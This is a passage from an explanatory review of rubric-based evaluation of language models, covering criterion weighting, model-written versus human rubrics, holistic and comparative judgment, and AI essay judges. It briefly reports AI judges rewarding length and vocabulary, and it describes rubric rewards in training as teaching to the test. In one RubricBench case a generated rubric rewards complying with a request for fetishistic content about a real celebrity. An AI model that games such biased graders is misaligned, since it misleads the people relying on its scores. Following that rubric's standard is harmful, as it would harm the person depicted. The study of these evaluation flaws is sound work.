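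One published case involves possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The pipeline had added a criterion that the answer should neither guarantee recovery nor state with certainty whether the condition was anaphylaxis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the criterion by telling the user that the symptoms were anaphylaxis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed by saying that they could be. The pipeline later deleted the criterion as "misaligned", meaning that the weaker model met it more often than the stronger one.

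Tkachenko and colleagues defend the deletion by arguing that criteria of this sort reward hedging over clarity. They also point out that the physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubric for this case included nothing about diagnostic certainty. Across eight answers, the deletions at this stage raised the rank correlation with the physicians' scores from 0.420 to 0.925. Their argument may well be right, since a person in danger needs a clear answer. But clarity and caution are both values, and the choice between them here depended partly on how GPT-5.1 tends to phrase things. The final rubric has no criterion on certainty and no sign that one was deleted. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, but an expert who gets only the final list has to notice the omission unaided.

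### Experts under contract

Human authorship solves part of this problem. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold, describes Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Its experts grade answers with a rubric that they write after consulting others in their field. One of them, the physician Alice Chiao, says she steps in when something in an answer could be misleading, alarmist or "not quite safe". These concerns conflict in the fever case, and a doctor who has treated patients for two decades can explain why she would give up some of one for another.

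But the consultation ends in a single rubric, which hides any disagreement among the experts, just as averaging the parents' weights hid theirs. The company also decides which experts to hire. Mercor once hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humor magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company really needed experts who understood how humor varies from place to place. Even if the comedians' rubrics were explicit, they could still make one small group's taste the standard for everyone.

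### Where the numbers come from

Models now set the weights even when a test is about values. *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to a set of Chinese values when a question contains a logical trap or a misleading premise. Ten graduate students in political theory wrote the 2,895 questions, each with an expert's reference answer. Doubao-Seed-1.6 then wrote the criteria for each question and gave them weights that add up to 1, usually with the highest weights on core value stances. People spot-checked the rubrics. Doubao-Seed-1.6 also judged the answers and was one of the 16 models tested, finishing fourth.

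To check the judge, Doubao, the researchers had two other models grade six of the systems on 15 percent of the questions, and the ranking of the six stayed the same. This makes it less likely that Doubao's verdicts distorted the results. The check doesn't test the weights, because it changed the judge but not the author of the rubrics.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, a preprint by a different group, doubt that a model can reliably weigh a whole list of criteria at once. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), has a model compare two criteria at a time and say which matters more for the prompt. The model makes each comparison in both orders, and a preference counts only if it holds in both. The results go into a matrix $A$. If criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ above 1, and $a_{ji}$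 is $1/\alpha$. Ties get 1. If the comparisons contradict each other too much (as when the first criterion beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first), the model repeats them once with its earlier reasons in view. The weights $w$ then solve

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. When the comparisons are fully consistent, this gives a criterion exactly $\alpha$ times the weight of one that it beats.

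Suppose the model ranks the urgent signs above the dose and the dose above brevity. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, almost exactly the 5, 3 and 2 of the fever rubric. Raising $\alpha$ to 4 changes them to 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The urgent signs then count more than 6 times as much as brevity, up from 2.5 times. So the model supplies only the order, and the researchers decide how far apart the weights are. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark and report that accuracy stays stable once $\alpha$ reaches 2. If so, accuracy on these benchmarks is little help in deciding which of the two trade-offs is right.

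Yang, Pan and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs with preference labels, including RubricBench, which comes with its own rubrics. They changed only the weights and kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers directly from a model | ICW |
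| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

ICW beats equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. (The paper's headline figure of 5.79 percent is a relative gain.) The middle column is a problem for *RubricHub* and *ABench*, which take their weights directly from a model. On these benchmarks, such weights predict preferences about as well as no weighting, and slightly worse on two of them. But the test is again agreement with preference labels, so a weighting that people would endorse on reflection could still score badly. Yang, Pan and colleagues also warn that in fields like healthcare the model may lack the knowledge needed to judge importance,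 and they suggest adding comparisons by experts.

Developers can also fit weights to preference data, as OpenAI did in 2024 for its Rule Based Rewards. In general, this means looking for weights that make the preferred answers score higher. In the fever case, a single label preferring B implies only that the penalty for needless alarm is greater than 1. Many such labels together narrow the range. The result is a readable number, but the people whose preferences produced it never said how bad they think needless alarm is.

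| Source of the weights | Examples | Who or what sets the trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | HealthBench, PRBench | Physicians, or professionals in law and finance |
| Fixed scale of labels | *Rubricon*, *Rubrics as Rewards* | A model picks the label, and researchers set its value |
| Fit to preference data | OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards | The people or models whose preferences the data record |
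| A model's own numbers | *RubricHub*, *ABench* | The model, within a range or a fixed total |
| A model's pairwise comparisons | ICW | The model sets the order, and researchers set the ratio |
| Equal weights by default | TICK | Whoever decides how many criteria each topic gets |

When all criteria have equal weight, which Yang, Pan and colleagues describe as common, the number of criteria for each quality determines how much that quality counts. In their example, a question about the capital of France, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct answer, Paris, because the rubric has more criteria for style than for accuracy.

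### Dividing a criterion changes its weight

Suppose the fever rubric's writer splits the dose criterion in two, "gives the right amount" and "says how often to give it", and makes each worth 3. Answer A meets both, so its total is now 5 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 8. The positive weights add up to 13, so A scores 8/13, or 0.62. Answer B still has 7 points and scores 7/13, or 0.54. B won by 0.7 to 0.5 before the split, but A now wins, although each dose criterion still has a stated weight of 3.

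An author with different priorities could reverse the result by splitting brevity into "is under 150 words" and "doesn't repeat itself", each worth 2. If B meets both, it wins again, by 9/15 to 8/15. Neither author has done anything improper, since splitting a broad criterion follows the advice in many rubric-writing guides, including the design rules in *RubricHub*, that each criterion should test one minimal thing. The ranking would stay the same if authors divided the weight along with the criterion (1.5 for each half of the dose criterion), but RubricHub's rules don't include this step.

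*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Meta, proposes a correction for overlapping criteria. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, itself divides criteria, and on JudgeBench it increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. A model writes a first rubric from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, on the grounds that it doesn't separate the answers well enough. The method discards new criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and a model removes those that largely repeat an existing criterion. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals.

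The weights then have to make up for whatever overlap remains. Shen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how well each criterion points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ records how much the criteria vary together apart from that. Adding a near-copy of a criterion increases the numerator, but also the denominator, because the two copies make the same mistakes. The method leaves out $\mu$, because estimating it would require preference labels, and estimates only $\Sigma$, which it can do from unlabeled answers. It then uses $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to decorrelate the verdicts and gives the transformed verdicts equal weight.

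If two criteria vary equally, have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and are unrelated to the rest, the correction gives each $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$ times the weight of a comparable independent criterion. When answers nearly always meet both halves of the split dose criterion or neither, $\rho$ is close to 1 and each half gets about 0.71 times that weight. Together they count about 1.41 times as much as a single criterion, instead of twice as much. The correction removes more than half of the double counting, but splitting the criterion still gives the dose extra weight.

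The correction also depends on which qualities occur together, not on what the criteria mean. If most answers that give a dose also warn against overdose, both criteria lose weight, even though a parent may care about each for its own sake. Because the method omits $\mu$, it has no measure of importance, an objection that Yang, Pan and colleagues also raise.

Shen and colleagues compare several versions on JudgeBench, with GPT-4o both writing the rubrics and judging the answers. Accuracy was 70.0 percent with equal weights, 72.4 with weights from a model and 73.3 with the correction for overlap, a range of 3.3 points. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote the rubric made a much larger difference. Simple rubrics based on the prompt alone gave 42.9 percent, worse than the 55.6 percent GPT-4o achieved without a rubric, while simple rubrics based on sample answers as well gave 66.8.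 In the three other combinations of judge and benchmark they tried, seeing sample answers again helped much more (by 9 to 15 points) than the choice of weights did (by 2.5 to 3.7), although the simple rubrics written with sample answers still did slightly worse than no rubric. This is some of the best evidence that the writing of the criteria can matter more than the weights attached to them. A reader of the finished rubric could not tell whether its author had seen any sample answers.

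### Auditing the instructions

Defenders of rubrics can reply that the instructions for writing them are also text, which developers can publish. Li and colleagues print theirs in full, so outsiders know about the rule that keeps the higher weight. Someone who thinks this rule makes the rubrics too demanding can object to it, replace it with an average and regenerate the rubrics.

Reading the instructions is also far more practical than reading the rubrics. Medicine makes up 27.1 percent of RubricHub, or about 30,000 rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria each, for a total of roughly 900,000 criteria. Nobody is going to debate them one at a time, but a group of doctors could debate a few pages of instructions in an afternoon, and changing one line would affect every rubric. An auditor could also run the same instructions several times, or with different models, to see how much the weights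 vary.

Even so, publication leaves much hidden. The instructions in RubricHub set a range of 0 to 10, so they don't show why a particular criterion got 8 rather than 5. They also don't show how much of a rubric came from its reference answer, or which considerations the model missed. A record of each rubric's history would fill some of these gaps. Tkachenko and colleagues publish one for two medical questions, listing the criteria that the pipeline added, the step that produced each addition, and the criteria that it deleted as "shallow" or "misaligned". Other developers could probably do the same with little extra work, since their pipelines already generate this information.

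Published instructions would help least with generators trained on preference data, such as those in *OpenRubrics* and Rubric-ARM, because what these generators learned about writing rubrics is stored in their parameters. People can still read each rubric and object to it. But to find out why such a generator keeps writing rubrics that favor short answers, someone has to study the training data or probe the model with test prompts, as with a reward model.

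## The case for holistic judgment

On a third view, some qualities belong to an answer as a whole, and a list of criteria is the wrong tool for judging them. Publishing the instructions behind a rubric wouldn't satisfy someone who holds this view, because a rubric may show its weighting clearly and still weigh the wrong things. For example, a wedding speech can name the couple, tell a story about each of them, include a joke and end within three minutes, and still bore everyone in the room. Adding "is moving" to the list doesn't help much, since a judge who can tell whether a speech is moving is already judging the whole speech.

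### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Teachers were arguing about holistic grading long before anyone graded chatbots. Later critics of rubrics have drawn heavily on Sadler's (2009) *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, which compares holistic grading with analytic grading, in which a teacher marks each criterion and usually combines the marks by a formula. Sadler assumes that each piece of work has a "true" grade and asks which method would come closer to it if graders made no mistakes. He concludes that the two methods would often produce different grades, and that holistic grading, done properly, would be more accurate.

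Sadler's argument covers only tasks with no single best response, such as essays, designs and consultations with clients. It excludes tasks where the criteria cover every aspect of quality, for example when engineers judge a method only by whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

He starts by describing how markers work, based on conversations with academics. They seldom reread an essay once per criterion. They form an overall impression, notice what stands out, and fill in the rubric afterward. If the total doesn't match their impression, many adjust the marks until it does. Sometimes a marker sees that an essay has a quality that matters a great deal but isn't in the rubric. She can't give credit for it, because she has promised students that only the listed criteria will count. Markers also often agree on the grade but disagree about the separate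 criteria.

Sadler traces these problems to the lists and to the arithmetic. Any list is only a sample of the possible criteria. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12, but he had once collected more than 50 from published lists and thought that more existed. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find an outstanding work that falls short on one of the criteria, or a mediocre work that is strong on all of them. Criteria that look distinct on paper also tend to overlap in use. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words because people learn to recognize them only through experience.

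Adding up points also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, whereas Sadler suspects that experts often think in terms of thresholds. Addition ignores interactions too, in which one quality changes the value of another. In the fever rubric, answer B gets 2 points for brevity, although it is short partly because it leaves out the dose. A parent might value brevity only in an answer that includes the dose. If the rubric gave credit for brevity only in such answers, B would drop from 7 points to 5 and tie with A. A developer can easily write one such rule, but six criteria have 15 possible pairs and over 40 larger combinations. Sadler doubts that more elaborate rules would be practical.

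Some of this applies less to language models. A model acting as judge can mark each criterion in a separate call, without knowing the total, which Sadler considers too laborious for people. A rubric written for a single prompt can also include criteria that a general essay rubric would miss. But an answer still gets no points for a merit that the rubric's author didn't foresee, and a weighted sum still ignores interactions between criteria.

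Sadler discusses evidence against his own position from research on expert judgment, where simple formulas have sometimes matched or beaten experts, and in some cases did almost as well with equal or even random weights. He replies that such formulas can be checked against an outside fact, such as the result of a scan, whereas nothing comparable exists for the quality of an essay. Researchers could use experts' overall judgments as the benchmark, but this would give priority to the judgments that analytic grading was supposed to replace. *OpenRubrics* and the work on pairwise weighting do much the same with rubrics for language models. Both test rubrics against preference labels, and by that test a rubric can never be better than the overall judgments behind the labels.

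He doesn't claim that this proves the case for holistic grading, which has a poor record of its own. Tired markers are inconsistent, a run of excellent essays lowers the grade of the mediocre one that follows, and what a teacher thinks of a student affects the mark. He expects the smaller judgments in analytic grading to have some of the same faults.

### The reply from defenders of rubrics

In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 93 excerpts from 27 publications that criticize rubrics. They found that few of the criticisms had direct or strong evidence behind them, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many critics assumed that teachers use rubrics only to assign grades, but teachers also use them to help students improve.

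*Revitalising rubrics*, Campbell and Bokhove's summary of the debate for teachers, applies the first complaint to Sadler, calling his evidence mainly anecdotal. This is a fair criticism of his observations about markers, since he gives no figures for how often any of them occurs. It doesn't affect his point about interactions, which follows from the formula. As an example of more empirical work, Campbell and Bokhove cite a 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues, which found that assessors tend to judge holistically and turn to the criteria afterward, as Sadler had described.

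The defense of rubrics as a learning aid doesn't carry over well to rubric rewards. Panadero and Jonsson, as Campbell and Bokhove report them, blame high stakes rather than rubrics for problems such as teaching to the test. They also cite studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected and to check their own work. In reinforcement learning, however, raising the score is the whole aim of training, which makes it a clear case of teaching to the test.

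### Comparative judgment

Comparative judgment is an attempt to make holistic grading reliable without dividing it into criteria. A judge sees two pieces of work and chooses the better one, without giving either a mark. Each piece appears in several pairs, usually with different judges. A statistical model then gives every piece a position on a scale so that the positions fit the choices as well as possible. Louis Thurstone, an American specialist in psychological measurement, developed the theory in the 1920s. In one common form of the model, the probability that essay X beats essay Y depends only on the distance between their positions $x$ and $y$:

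$$P(X \text{ beats } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - y)}}$$

If X beats Y three times out of four, the model places X about 1.1 units higher. If Y beats Z just as often, X is about 2.2 units above Z, so the model predicts that X would beat Z nine times out of ten, even if no judge compared them. (Developers often fit preference reward models with the same formula.) The method also removes one source of unfairness in ordinary marking, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can make the same choice between two essays.

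No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement assessments for schools, argues that people are better at comparing than at rating. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes a demonstration with eight shades of purple. Most people get fewer than half right when they judge one shade at a time, but all eight right when they compare them. Essays are more complicated than shades of purple, and experienced teachers mark them using standards that nobody has for colors.

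### AI judges and what they respond to

No More Marking first asked language models to mark essays against a rubric, and found that they made large, inexplicable errors. The company got better results when it asked them to choose the better essay in a pair. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI judges agreed with 83 percent of them. On a scale from about 300 to 700, the teachers and the AI differed by more than 80 points in only 0.24 percent of the teachers' decisions.

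In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon reviewed a year of this work. Two people comparing pieces of creative writing agree about 85 percent of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time. The AI judges agree with each other more often than people do. The AI judges' scores also show children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. Christodoulou and Wheadon conclude that the AI judges broadly value what people value. Both are executives of the company that sells the service, so outside tests would also be useful.

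They also explain that agreement isn't enough, because a judge that measured only essay length would be perfectly consistent. If AI judges rewarded long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach it. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to win an undeserved top mark, but the company still plans to test the system with deliberate attacks. The company also recommends that people make 10 percent of the choices, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice.

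An outside test of a related task gives some support to the worry about length. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report published in May 2026, tested three AI models on marking psychology exam essays from three British universities. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. These effects were small, but they were nearly absent from the human marks. The models also agreed much more closely with each other than with the human markers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, every pair of models scored above 0.74, while the models' combined marks scored between 0.33 and 0.61 against the human marks, depending on the university. AI judges can evidently agree because they share a bias. The models gave marks instead of choosing the better of two essays, so the results may not apply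 to comparative judgment.

The AI judges in schools aren't purely holistic either. No More Marking typically gives them criteria, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), so their choices resemble implicit aggregation. The 83 percent figure therefore doesn't show how well a judge would do without criteria. The company is also working on a religious education project that reverses the order, with the AI first judging the essays and then describing what the best ones have in common and what the weakest ones do. Sadler similarly recommends that students learn to judge whole works and let the criteria emerge as they do so.

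### A Korean essay rubric

In the preprint *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) show how much a total score can depend on qualities that few readers would put first. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six written by students and 24 by four language models. Their rubric had 16 criteria and gave expression 50 of its 100 points. The national framework that the graders adapted gives expression only 10 of its 45 points.

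The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, account for 8.19 points, or 44.7 percent of the gap. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, which required errors in fewer than 1 percent of words, and 70 reached the maximum for register. The students did better on other things:

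| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Agreement among readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | 0.23 |
| Creative wording or style | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Total score | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | 0.82 |

The students averaged higher than any single model on the first two criteria and tied with one model, Qwen2, on creative wording. In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement, and the three low values are so uncertain that the true agreement could be zero. On natural phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students and another rated every model below them. The scale for creative content was also crude, allowing only scores of 0 or 10.

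A supporter of holistic judgment can point out that the models earned much of their lead on things that are easy to check, and that the students did best on qualities that are hard to define. But the weighting doesn't explain the whole lead. Without the two formal criteria, the models would still lead by 10.16 points, partly because they gave more evidence and organized their paragraphs better. Even if the rubric also tripled the weight of the three criteria in the table, the models would lead by a fraction of a point.

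The study is also too small and unusual to settle much. It has only two student essays for each of three school levels. The readers wrote the rubric after discussing earlier essays whose sources they had learned. They also guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it, so their beliefs about AI writing may have influenced their marks. They scored the essays only with the rubric, and an overall judgment might have favored either side. Park and Han conclude that researchers should keep rubrics and report the results for each criterion. If the readers had given only overall verdicts, nobody could have seen that spelling mattered so much or that the readers disagreed about what sounds natural.

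### Contesting a holistic verdict

A critic of a holistic verdict has no individual item to contest. A parent who hears only that answer B is better can ask for a second opinion, but she can't dispute a specific penalty or point to a mistake in the first opinion. The judge may offer reasons, but in holistic grading, as Sadler describes it, the judge reaches a verdict first and then finds the reasons by reflecting on it. Refuting one of those reasons doesn't change the verdict by any definite amount.

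Comparative judgment makes an appeal even harder, because a pupil's score depends on many comparisons with other pupils' essays. In a discussion on No More Marking's site, one participant doubted that re-marking would mean anything once AI had done the initial marking at scale. New judges could repeat the comparisons, but that would produce a second score without explaining the first. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, lists a lack of transparency about how AI awards marks as one possible cause of unfair marking in *Using AI in marking* (2026).

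Sadler thinks rubrics have a similar problem that is harder to notice. If markers choose the grade first and fill in the criteria to match, the breakdown doesn't show how they reached it. He says the procedure creates a "veil of rigour" that makes it hard for students to question the process or the result. This is a serious objection to implicit aggregation, since the written criteria may have had little to do with the mark. It is weaker against HealthBench, which has separate verdicts and a published formula. A critic can dispute any single verdict. They can also propose a criterion the physicians left out, unless it is a quality nobody can put into words.

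## How rubrics written by models differ from those written by people

If language models and people tend to include and omit the same things when they write rubrics, developers could hand the writing to a model without much effect on the weighting of values, and save a great deal of labor. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its benchmark for AI research assistants took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. But if models tend to write different criteria, a developer who delegates the writing also changes what counts as a good answer, perhaps without noticing.

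### A test on misleading pairs

The preprint *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, which already recorded which answer people preferred. It includes a pair only if the request had several stated or implied requirements, the worse answer looked better on the surface, or AI judges made at least two kinds of reasoning error on the pair. A worse answer could look better by being at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.

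Annotators then wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria (usually 4 to 6) for each request, without seeing the answers. Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the preferred answer, compared with 50 for guessing.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
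| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |

Five of the seven judges gained less than 5 points from writing their own rubrics. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, about 26 on average. (The paper calls this a 27 percent gap, but the figures are percentage points. It also lists the gap for GPT-OSS-120B as 27.3, but the scores differ by 28.3.) By comparison, Yang, Pan and colleagues raised accuracy on this benchmark by 2.4 points by changing only the weights.

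Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. The people chose the preferred answer 92 percent of the time with human rubrics, but only 61 percent of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini's accuracy on the same pairs was 83 percent with the human rubrics and 54 percent with its own. On these pairs, using Gemini's rubrics instead of human ones lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while using Gemini as the judge instead of people lowered it by 7 to 9.

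Using more computation didn't improve the rubrics written by models. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 percent when it sampled 4 rubrics per request and 46.8 percent when it sampled 32. Two rounds of revising its rubric took its score from 46.7 to 45.7 percent. Gemini-3-Flash's score hardly changed in either test. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 percent with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3 percent with eight. The models' rubrics apparently lacked a few important considerations that more sampling and revision didn't add.

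The difference was greatest for safety, which makes up 7 percent of the pairs. Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3 percent on safety pairs with a generated rubric and 91.3 percent with a human one. One user asked for fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, while the generated one required the answer to supply all the requested details.

### Missing and unnecessary criteria

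Zhang and colleagues compared criteria generated by five existing methods with criteria written by people. They counted a generated criterion as matching a human one only if essentially the same answers would pass or fail under both. The best method, CheckEval, recovered 53.8 percent of the human criteria, and the worst, TICK, 26.3 percent. CheckEval may have done best because it starts from general criteria that people selected.

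Between 54.1 and 76.2 percent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, but the term seems too harsh. CheckEval produces 14.6 criteria on average, and even if a list of 15 contained all 5 criteria from a human rubric, the other two-thirds would count as hallucinations. Strict matching also penalizes splitting a criterion. If a model split the dose criterion in the fever rubric into amount and frequency, neither would be met by exactly the same answers as the original, so the model would appear to have missed the dose and invented two criteria. Length can't explain all the mismatches, though, because RocketEval produces only 4.4 criteria on average and more than half of those match nothing.

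In another comparison, Claude 4.5 Haiku rated the necessity of 574 human criteria and 732 generated ones on a scale from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9 percent of the generated criteria and 10.1 percent of the human ones, though the average ratings were close, at 3.68 and 3.83. The generated criteria were also more often extremely rigid (12.8 percent, compared with 7.7 percent), for instance requiring exact phrases or word counts.

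The model's ratings are weak evidence that models invent requirements. A reviewer had already removed non-essential items from the human rubrics, yet the model still rated a tenth of the remaining criteria as unnecessary. Either the reviewer missed many such items, or the model failed to recognize some requirements that people had in mind but hadn't stated. If the model failed, its ratings may overstate how many human criteria are unnecessary and understate how many of another model's criteria are. Missing criteria are a more serious problem, since the experiment with two random human criteria shows how much they affect the verdicts.

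### How far the gap generalizes

Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected hard pairs, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to ordinary requests. In many ordinary pairs the better answer also looks better, and a judge with a mediocre rubric, or none, would choose it. The human rubrics also went through quality control that the generated ones didn't, including some checks against model answers to see whether the criteria told good answers from bad ones. And the models wrote their rubrics from simple prompts, without the sample answers that helped so much in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. (The human annotators didn't see sample answers while writing either, so in that respect the comparison was fair.)

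A deeper problem is that the human rubrics don't represent what any one person would write. Two annotators wrote separate drafts, and a senior reviewer combined them, keeping only what both supported and removing anything subjective or ambiguous. If two parents disagreed about whether an answer about a fever should lose points for causing needless alarm, this procedure would probably drop the criterion. The comparison is therefore between a model's rubrics and human rubrics from which most disagreements have been removed.

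The paper doesn't report how much the two annotators' drafts overlapped. A model that recovers 53.8 percent would be far from human if one annotator's draft typically contained 90 percent of the other's criteria, but much like another annotator if the drafts shared only half. The recall scores therefore show that models differ from a reviewed consensus, but not that they differ from people more than people differ from each other.

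In one published failure, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate, ask for it and avoid guessing. The model-generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3 percent and calculates a total. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a clear mistake by the model. Guessing without saying so would be a mistake, but many users would rather have an estimate with a stated assumption than a question. The human-written rubric puts caution ahead of immediate usefulness, and other annotators could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

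Two rubrics can also contain different criteria and still favor the same answers. *GenRubric* (2026), a preprint, therefore compares how generated and expert rubrics rank the same answers, using 700 questions from healthcare, finance, law and research. *RubricRAG* (2026), another preprint, measures both the missing criteria and the correlation between the resulting scores. The accuracy figures in *RubricBench* partly address this problem because they depend only on which answer wins, so they are better evidence of a real difference than the recall scores.

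### General qualities and particular requests

Models' criteria look much closer to people's when the models only have to name general qualities. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for whole tasks, such as summarizing news or holding a conversation, rather than for individual prompts, and checked how many matched the criteria people had used to rate four existing datasets. When the models saw only the task description, an average of 91 percent matched for conversation, 87 percent for following instructions, 73 percent for biomedical summaries and 61 percent for news summaries. The share that matched in *RubricBench* never exceeded 46 percent.

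The two papers counted matches differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But it's plausible that models have learned the usual criteria, such as coherence and fluency, and have more trouble working out what a particular request calls for. In a rubric for questions about a child's fever, for example, any model can write that the advice should be accurate, but it's harder to realize that the answer should ask for the child's age.

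Rubrics that use the same words can also produce different scores. Siro and colleagues describe evaluation by models as "consistent within models but fragmented across them". When models scored answers with their own rubrics, they agreed with each other only to a limited extent. A model's scores also matched human scores less closely than they matched its own scores under a slightly different prompt. So a developer who replaces one model with another may change the weighting of values even if both models put "coherence" at the top of their rubrics.

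The evidence for consistency within a model is mixed. Siro and colleagues compared the scores each model gave with and without worked examples in the prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.95 and exceeded 0.8 in only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. When the models used human rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and instruction following, but at under 0.3 for biomedical summaries. A human-written criterion won't help much if the model can't tell whether a medical summary is accurate.

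All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less fragmented. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a preprint, two recent models from different companies applied the same rubric, which its developers had refined using human judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the experts' overall verdicts on 86.0 percent of 200 responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6 percent. However, the developers had refined the rubric using these same responses, and the test measured how models apply a rubric, not whether they would write similar ones.

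### Local knowledge and deliberate omissions

Sometimes a model writes a bad criterion because it doesn't understand the subject. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues held workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants discussed images of objects from their own communities, including a braille notetaker, a drum called the mridangam and the Kasavu saree. The researchers turned the participants' comments into yes-or-no criteria and compared these with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote.

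GPT-4o's rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the mridangam left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree overlapped substantially with the community's, and both included the golden border. A model may well be a good substitute for people only on subjects that its training data cover thoroughly. The researchers, whose team included community members, made this comparison themselves, so they knew who had written each rubric.

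Writing the community rubrics also required settling disagreements. Participants disagreed about whether a white cane with red reflective tape was an appropriate image of a guide cane, so the researchers left the tape out of the rubric, a decision they acknowledge was value-laden. They counted an image as appropriate only if it met every criterion. The resulting verdicts matched the majority of participants for over 80 percent of the workshop images, though the researchers had written the rubrics from discussions of those same images. Participants had disagreed with one another on a third of the images.

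Even when a rubric came from the community, a model didn't always apply it as the community intended. A researcher found that none of 50 generated images of a Keralan racing boat met all the criteria, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 17 percent of them. GPT-4o did worst on criteria about shapes and spatial arrangements, such as the form of the boat's stern.

In September 2026, Meta published work on expert writing in computer science, a subject that models know well. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's research blog, the researchers removed sections from published papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. Without a rubric, AI judges preferred the replacement in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 wrote, the replacement scored higher every time. The early rubrics tended to reward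 breadth and polish, and to penalize the original sections for deliberate omissions.

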